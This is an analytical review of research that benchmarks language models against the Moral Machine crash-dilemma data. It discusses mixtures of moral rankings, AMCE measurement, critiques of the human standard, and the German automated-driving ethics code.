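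The website collected too few answers per person to check individuals' preferences for cycles. The data in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) contain 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. Researchers can still estimate individual priorities by assuming that people vary around a group average. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) did this for 99 Danish visitors with 13 answers each and found that their priorities differed. Applying this method to the single-character dilemmas could help show whether the 26% comes from a distinct group of people.

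Gemma 4 31B has only one ranking, which resembles the human ranking that favors vulnerable people (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B has two, and neither resembles either of the main human rankings. In one of the two, pregnant women are among those to spare, but babies in strollers are among those to sacrifice. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models barely correlate (0.06).

Chawla and colleagues say that the newer, larger Gemma 4 31B succeeded at alignment where the older Gemma failed. That is generous, since the newer model matches only the largest part of the human answers. The two models also differ in both size and generation, so comparing them can't show which made the difference.

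### Other explanations for the mixture

Correlated noise could produce some of the same results. If a model weighs age more heavily in one answer than in the next, the scores of all the old characters rise or fall together. Comparisons between two old people then become more reliable than comparisons between an old person and a young one, as with the old man, the old woman and the athlete. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from multiple rankings. Counting outright cycles would help, because symmetric noise around one ranking can weaken a majority preference but never reverse it.

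The rankings also lack independent confirmation. The fit uses only how often a model picked each character over each other one, with no information about which answers came from the same ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

Pooling different prompts may also make a model's answers look like a mixture of preferences. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which of two short scenes was morally worse. Each scene violated one of seven principles, such as fairness or loyalty. Six levels of severity and two orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error.

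Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. A single ranking fitted 36 sets if it only had to agree with the majority choice in each pair, but only 8 if it had to predict each choice at least 90% of the time. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a mixture and a single ranking. Averaging can produce a fit to a mixture even when none of the individual sets fits one, as happened with Gemini. If all the individual sets fit a mixture, their average must fit one too.

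Chawla and colleagues checked for intransitivity within each combination of wording and order, but they fitted the mixture of rankings to answers pooled across combinations. Some of the Moral Machine rankings could therefore reflect different reactions to the prompts, which weakens the case for reading them as separate systems of values. Fitting the mixture separately to each combination would show whether the same rankings reappear.

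The two studies don't contradict each other outright, because a mixture can predict better than one ranking without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues tested for an exact fit, while Chawla and colleagues tested for better prediction. The studies also used different scenes.

People seem to do better than models on the exact question. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found that every participant's moral choices were compatible with a mixture of consistent rankings. But the test is more lenient for people than for models, because researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers, and a small violation can be attributed to chance.

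Models are more consistent on some subjects than on others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investment portfolios, and their transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. GPT-5.2 was also the most consistent model in the moral test, where one ranking agreed with its majority choices in 10 of 12 sets.

### What this means for a single AMCE profile

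An AMCE correctly averages a model's choices even when those choices are intransitive. As Takemoto notes, conjoint analysis doesn't assume that respondents choose in any particular way, so the average is correct whether the model follows one ranking, several or none.

Treating the nine values as one set of priorities is a problem if a model switches between rankings, because opposite preferences can then cancel out within that model, just as they can between people in the human averages. For example, an AMCE near zero for social status could come from two rankings with clear but opposite preferences about status.

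The human profile may also average over conflicting preferences. Its AMCEs for age and status are both positive, which suggests a respondent who values both youth and high status. If the mixture explanation is correct, some of the choices behind these averages protect children at the expense of executives, and others do the opposite.

Comparisons between models can mislead for the same reason. Chawla and colleagues found that Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, although some of their component rankings disagree. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar component rankings but differ overall. Measuring a model's distance from humans has the same weakness. Two models with identical AMCEs get the same distance even if one applies a single ranking and the other switches between opposing ones.

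These results can't show how often that happens in the standard test. Comparing single characters leaves out group size, passengers and swerving, and the mixture scores each character but doesn't estimate the effect of each attribute. Researchers could give a model the full dilemmas repeatedly under one fixed prompt, then check whether several AMCE profiles predict its answers to new dilemmas better than a single profile does.

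## Disputes over using the Moral Machine as a standard

The distance from humans measures how far a model's answers are from the average answers of the Moral Machine's visitors. A small distance is desirable only if those averages reflect what people want and cars should do what people want. Critics have disputed both assumptions since the results appeared in 2018, and the researchers who ran the experiment have replied to some of these critics.

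### The volunteers

Visitors found the website themselves, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues defend this method by arguing that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and that testing nine attributes in every sample would be close to impossible. They add that their visitors probably resemble the people who will buy self-driving cars first.

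Their results also suggest that the shortage of women matters little. In their regressions, no personal characteristic of the respondents changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. Raising the share of women from 27% to 50% should therefore change an AMCE by at most about 0.23 × 0.1 ≈ 0.02, far less than the gaps of 0.3 or more between many models and people.

The mix of countries could matter more, because the worldwide AMCEs pool all the decisions and so give more weight to countries with more visitors. In the cluster analysis, the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Weighting every country equally would change the averages but keep them within the range of the country values. For social status, that range is about 0.2 to 0.5, so a model with an AMCE of 0.5 could appear to match the human average or exaggerate it, depending on the weights.

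Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents by age, sex, income and education, but reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as an interest in moral puzzles. Bigman and Gray provide a better check with a separate sample. They recruited 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. About half of these people had to choose which of two kinds of people a car should kill, with no other option. Bigman and Gray report that the answers closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results. The main pattern therefore doesn't seem to come from the Moral Machine's reliance on volunteers, at least in these two Western countries.

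The two studies also found preferences of different sizes. In Bigman and Gray's forced choice, 87.7% of people would save women over men, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine website spared women in about 55% of decisions. Bigman and Gray asked about one attribute at a time, so even a slight preference was enough to decide the answer. On the website, the traffic situation also varied and could outweigh that preference.

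Whether a model appears to amplify a human preference depends on how people were asked about it. Claude 3 Opus spares women in 85% of decisions, which looks like a large exaggeration compared with the human figure of 55%, but not compared with the human figure of 87.7%. The two human figures measure different things, since one is the share of people who chose a rule and the other is a share of decisions.

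### Offering equal treatment

Bigman and Gray gave half of their sample a third option, to treat the lives of both groups equally. When the groups differed by gender, 97.9% chose it, and when they differed by age, about 80% did. It was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer. They conclude that people appear to want unequal treatment because the Moral Machine forces them to choose between the groups.

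They support this with a thought experiment. If the website had made visitors choose between Black and white people, the averages might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't show that the visitors wanted self-driving cars to discriminate by race.

In a second study, 843 Americans could choose a car that ignores personal features when deciding whom to save and whom to kill. Most preferred the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obey the law.

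In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the structure of the situation, such as the number of people and whether the car had to swerve. The other's also depended on age, gender, status and other personal features. The first car received 89.9% of the votes. But participants could not choose which personal features the second car used, so someone who wanted to favour children but not executives had no car to vote for. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using all of these features together than against favouring the young.

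Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), object that the first two options in the original study mention killing while the third, equal treatment, does not, which makes it sound more attractive. They point out that one could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In the second study, where the third option did mention killing, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but by only about five points for gender. The second study also used a different sample, so the wording may not fully account for these drops.

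Awad and colleagues also argue that the website's visitors could have ignored age and chosen on other grounds, such as the traffic signal. If millions had done so, the AMCE for age would have been near zero instead of 0.49. This shows that most visitors used age when they had to choose, but not that they would want a law or a carmaker to require its use.

Their best evidence comes from a part of the website that they had not published before. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each attribute to show how much it should matter, and the midpoint meant treating both sides equally. The reply by Awad and colleagues covers 585,531 users who moved at least one slider:

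| Attributes | Preference in the dilemmas | Most common slider position |
|---|---|---|
| Species, number, age, law | strong or moderate | favours one side |
| Fitness, gender, passenger or pedestrian, staying on course | weak | equal |
| Social status | moderate, for higher status | equal |

Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, based on the 13 dilemmas just completed, rather than at the midpoint. This may have pulled the final positions towards the forced choices. Awad and colleagues repeated the analysis using only sliders that people had moved, and found the same pattern. That reduces the problem but can't remove it, because people may have moved a slider only part of the way to their actual preference.

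The result on status is the most convincing, because in that case users moved away from the position their own choices had suggested. Awad and colleagues accept that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias against low-status people that the same users would not want a car to act on.

The two teams therefore agree on more than their exchange suggests. With either method, the most common answer is to treat people equally regardless of gender, fitness or status. The serious disagreement is about age, since most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equality while most slider users favoured the young. Neither side offers much support for a human standard that rewards a model for favouring executives.

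Like the website's visitors, language models can't choose a policy of ignoring gender. Researchers could give models Bigman and Gray's three options, in both the gentle and the harsh wording, and compare their answers with the human percentages.

### Certain deaths and uncertain crashes

A real car would have to act on estimates of who is in front of it and who might survive. bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite several critics of the experiment's design, including Schuessler (*The probability problems of the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2024). Awad and colleagues had already conceded that outcomes known with certainty are unrealistic. This simplification matters for the standard only if it hides differences between respondents.

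The Moral Machine's human data can't show whether people protect the larger group or minimise expected deaths, because every risk in its dilemmas is 100%. The two rules can conflict when risks differ. Suppose a car can continue, with a 20% risk of death for each of three pedestrians, or swerve, with a 90% risk for its only passenger. Continuing leads to 0.6 expected deaths and swerving to 0.9, so a respondent who always protects the larger group swerves, while one who minimises expected deaths continues. In the Moral Machine, these two respondents give the same answers and get the same AMCE for number. A model that matches the human data could therefore follow either rule.

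Mistakes about identity have a simpler effect. If a car misjudges which group is younger in 10% of age dilemmas, a policy with an AMCE of 0.49 produces an actual AMCE of 0.8 × 0.49 ≈ 0.39.

The Moral Machine website has symbols for injury and for an unknown outcome, but Awad and colleagues used them only in a mode where visitors design their own scenarios. Allowing death, injury or an unknown fate for each of the two groups would have multiplied the 26 million possible dilemmas by nine. Xu and colleagues later showed that an experiment can include risks if it drops some other attributes.

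### From public opinion to policy

Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) wrote a letter to *Nature* titled *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Etienne (2021) goes further in the full title of *The dark side of the 'Moral Machine'*, calling it a fallacy to compute ethical decisions for self-driving cars.

According to *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the Moral Machine researchers find out what the public would prefer, then use the results both to claim that the public accepts these preferences and to persuade buyers and manufacturers that the cars follow the best solution. The paper attacks this reasoning and accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about morality, the law and the abilities of current vehicles.

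The weak step in arguing for the Moral Machine as a standard is assuming that the most popular choice is the best one. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) describes the preferences in the published results, which include saving fit and wealthy people and sacrificing people who are old, overweight or homeless. Few people would defend those preferences as a policy, however many responses they were based on.

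Awad and colleagues reply that they are describing people's opinions. In a footnote in their supplement, they say that they don't endorse valuing some humans above others or suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the grounds in the experiment. In the main article, they say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, but argue that ethicists' rules would be useless if citizens rejected them and refused to buy the cars. A government that gives children no special protection, for example, would have to explain its decision and expect a backlash when a car killed a child.

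This is a good defence of collecting the data, because a forecast of public anger is useful whether or not the anger is justified. But the article goes beyond description in places. Awad and colleagues present the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for discussing universal machine ethics, and they hope that machines will "unerringly follow" what a community decides is right. Averaging millions of separate clicks is a poor substitute for a community's decision, because the visitors didn't hear each other's reasons or vote on a rule. The researchers seem to recognise this when they say the website was meant to start a global conversation.

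The defence helps researchers less when they use the data to grade language models. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) links the growth of machine ethics to the spread of learning algorithms from the laboratory into society. A developer who releases such a system would like a test with correct answers. Crash dilemmas have no agreed correct answers, so researchers use the human average instead and treat a model's similarity to it as a measure of quality.

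Bin Ahmad and Takemoto write that larger models "generally make better ethical decisions", but their evidence is that larger models' AMCEs tend to be closer to the human ones. Takemoto had earlier criticised the models' strong preference for sparing women because it conflicts with norms of equal treatment, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. People also prefer to spare women, though less strongly, so if equal treatment is the right norm, it counts against the human standard as well as the models.

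### The German ethics code

The clearest alternative standard is the German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving. A government commission proposed its rules in 2017, and in 2018 Awad and colleagues described them as the only official guidelines at the time on the ethical choices of self-driving cars.

Two of the rules bear directly on the Moral Machine. Rule 7 gives human life priority over animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features, such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. If status counts as a personal feature, as gender and fitness plausibly do, the rules translate into AMCEs as follows:

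| Attribute | German code | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Age | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2 |
| Gender | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fitness | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Social status | 0 | 0.3 | – |
| Number | left open | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Take the first four rows, for which all the values are known. GPT-4o's distance from people is

√(0.3² + 0.29² + 0² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.51

and its distance from the code is

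√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.26

The human averages are a distance of √(0.4² + 0.49² + 0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.67 from the code. GPT-4o has a sizeable error on these attributes when judged by similarity to people, but it is much closer to the code than people are. The missing value for status could change that only if GPT-4o favoured one side in more than 84% of status decisions, compared with 65% for people.

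An imaginary model shows how the usual score treats a car that obeys the code. Suppose its AMCEs are 1 for species and zero for age, gender, fitness and status, and it matches people exactly on the other four attributes. Its distance from humans is

√(0.4² + 0.49² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.73

The January 2024 version of GPT-4, which favours women in 70% of decisions, has a distance of 0.6. The usual score therefore ranks GPT-4 above a model that follows both rules perfectly. Even a model that had no preference on status and fitness but matched people on everything else would have a distance of 0.36, all of it a penalty for treating people equally.

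The code also has gaps as a standard. A respondent who decides by flipping a coin fully satisfies rule 9 but saves pets over humans half the time. The later versions of GPT-3.5 show slightly weaker preferences than GPT-4o on age, gender and fitness taken together, but they spare the pets in 40% of decisions. A lack of preference on personal features is a good sign only if the model clearly responds to something else.

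An AMCE of zero also doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature. A model that saved the young when nobody was breaking the law, and the old when somebody was, could score zero on age while using age in every decision. Rule 9 applies to each decision, not to the average. A stricter test would swap the ages of the two groups, keep everything else fixed, and count how often the model changed which side it saved.

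Other parts of the code are harder to turn into numbers. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite a guideline warning against purely utilitarian decisions. This could count against GPT-4's near-total preference for saving larger groups, although rule 9 leaves that choice open. Awad and colleagues quote a provision that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people. On one reading, passengers create the risk and pedestrians don't, so GPT-4o's strong preference for saving pedestrians would be closer to the code than the weak preference people show. It is less clear whether a jaywalker counts as uninvolved.

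The code is also open to dispute, because it comes from one country and its ban on considering age conflicts with a preference found to some degree in every region. But unlike the human averages, which only record what people chose, the code sets out what a car should do and can be debated on those terms.

### Real driving

The practical case for these tests depends on language models influencing how cars behave. Takemoto wrote in 2023 that the car industry expected to use systems such as ChatGPT to help vehicles make decisions. By the end of 2024, bin Ahmad and Takemoto saw speed as a serious obstacle, because a car has to decide within milliseconds and the large models with the most human-like answers are too slow. They also noted that work on adapting language models to driving had concentrated on perception, control and navigation, with little attention to ethics.

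At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres every second. Extended reasoning, which seems to bring small models closer to people, would lengthen the delay. If a model wrote 100 tokens a second, the 2,639 tokens that Qwen3.5 averaged in Madur's test would take about 26 seconds. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest distillation as one remedy, which trains a small, fast model to imitate a large one. The small model would probably learn the large one's biases too.

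The experiments collected answers to crash dilemmas presented in words or pictures, and none used a moving car. They can't show whether a model controlling or advising a vehicle would ever face such a dilemma, or whether it would make the same choice.

Nobody knows how often human drivers face such a dilemma. Awad and colleagues explain that drivers who die can't report one, and survivors may not have noticed they were in one. They argue that society should agree on rules in advance, however rare the cases are. That is a reason to have a rule, but it doesn't make the nine AMCEs a good overall measure of a driving system. Awad and colleagues also say that cars will more often have to divide a risk between road users when harm is possible but avoidable. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto acknowledge that the dilemmas leave out road users' intentions and everyday low-risk decisions, and they mention traffic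 scenes in virtual reality as a more realistic alternative. Yoldas and colleagues tested models on one everyday low-risk decision, whether a car should stop for a pedestrian.

Some of the choices may also depend on information that a car doesn't need. Bigman and Gray observe that a car can treat people equally by not detecting their gender, age or social class, which suits the technical abilities of current vehicles. The prompts in the language model experiments supply these details, such as that one pedestrian is an executive and the other is homeless. A carmaker that wanted to follow rule 9 could leave such descriptions out of the model's input, although a model that receives camera images might still infer them.
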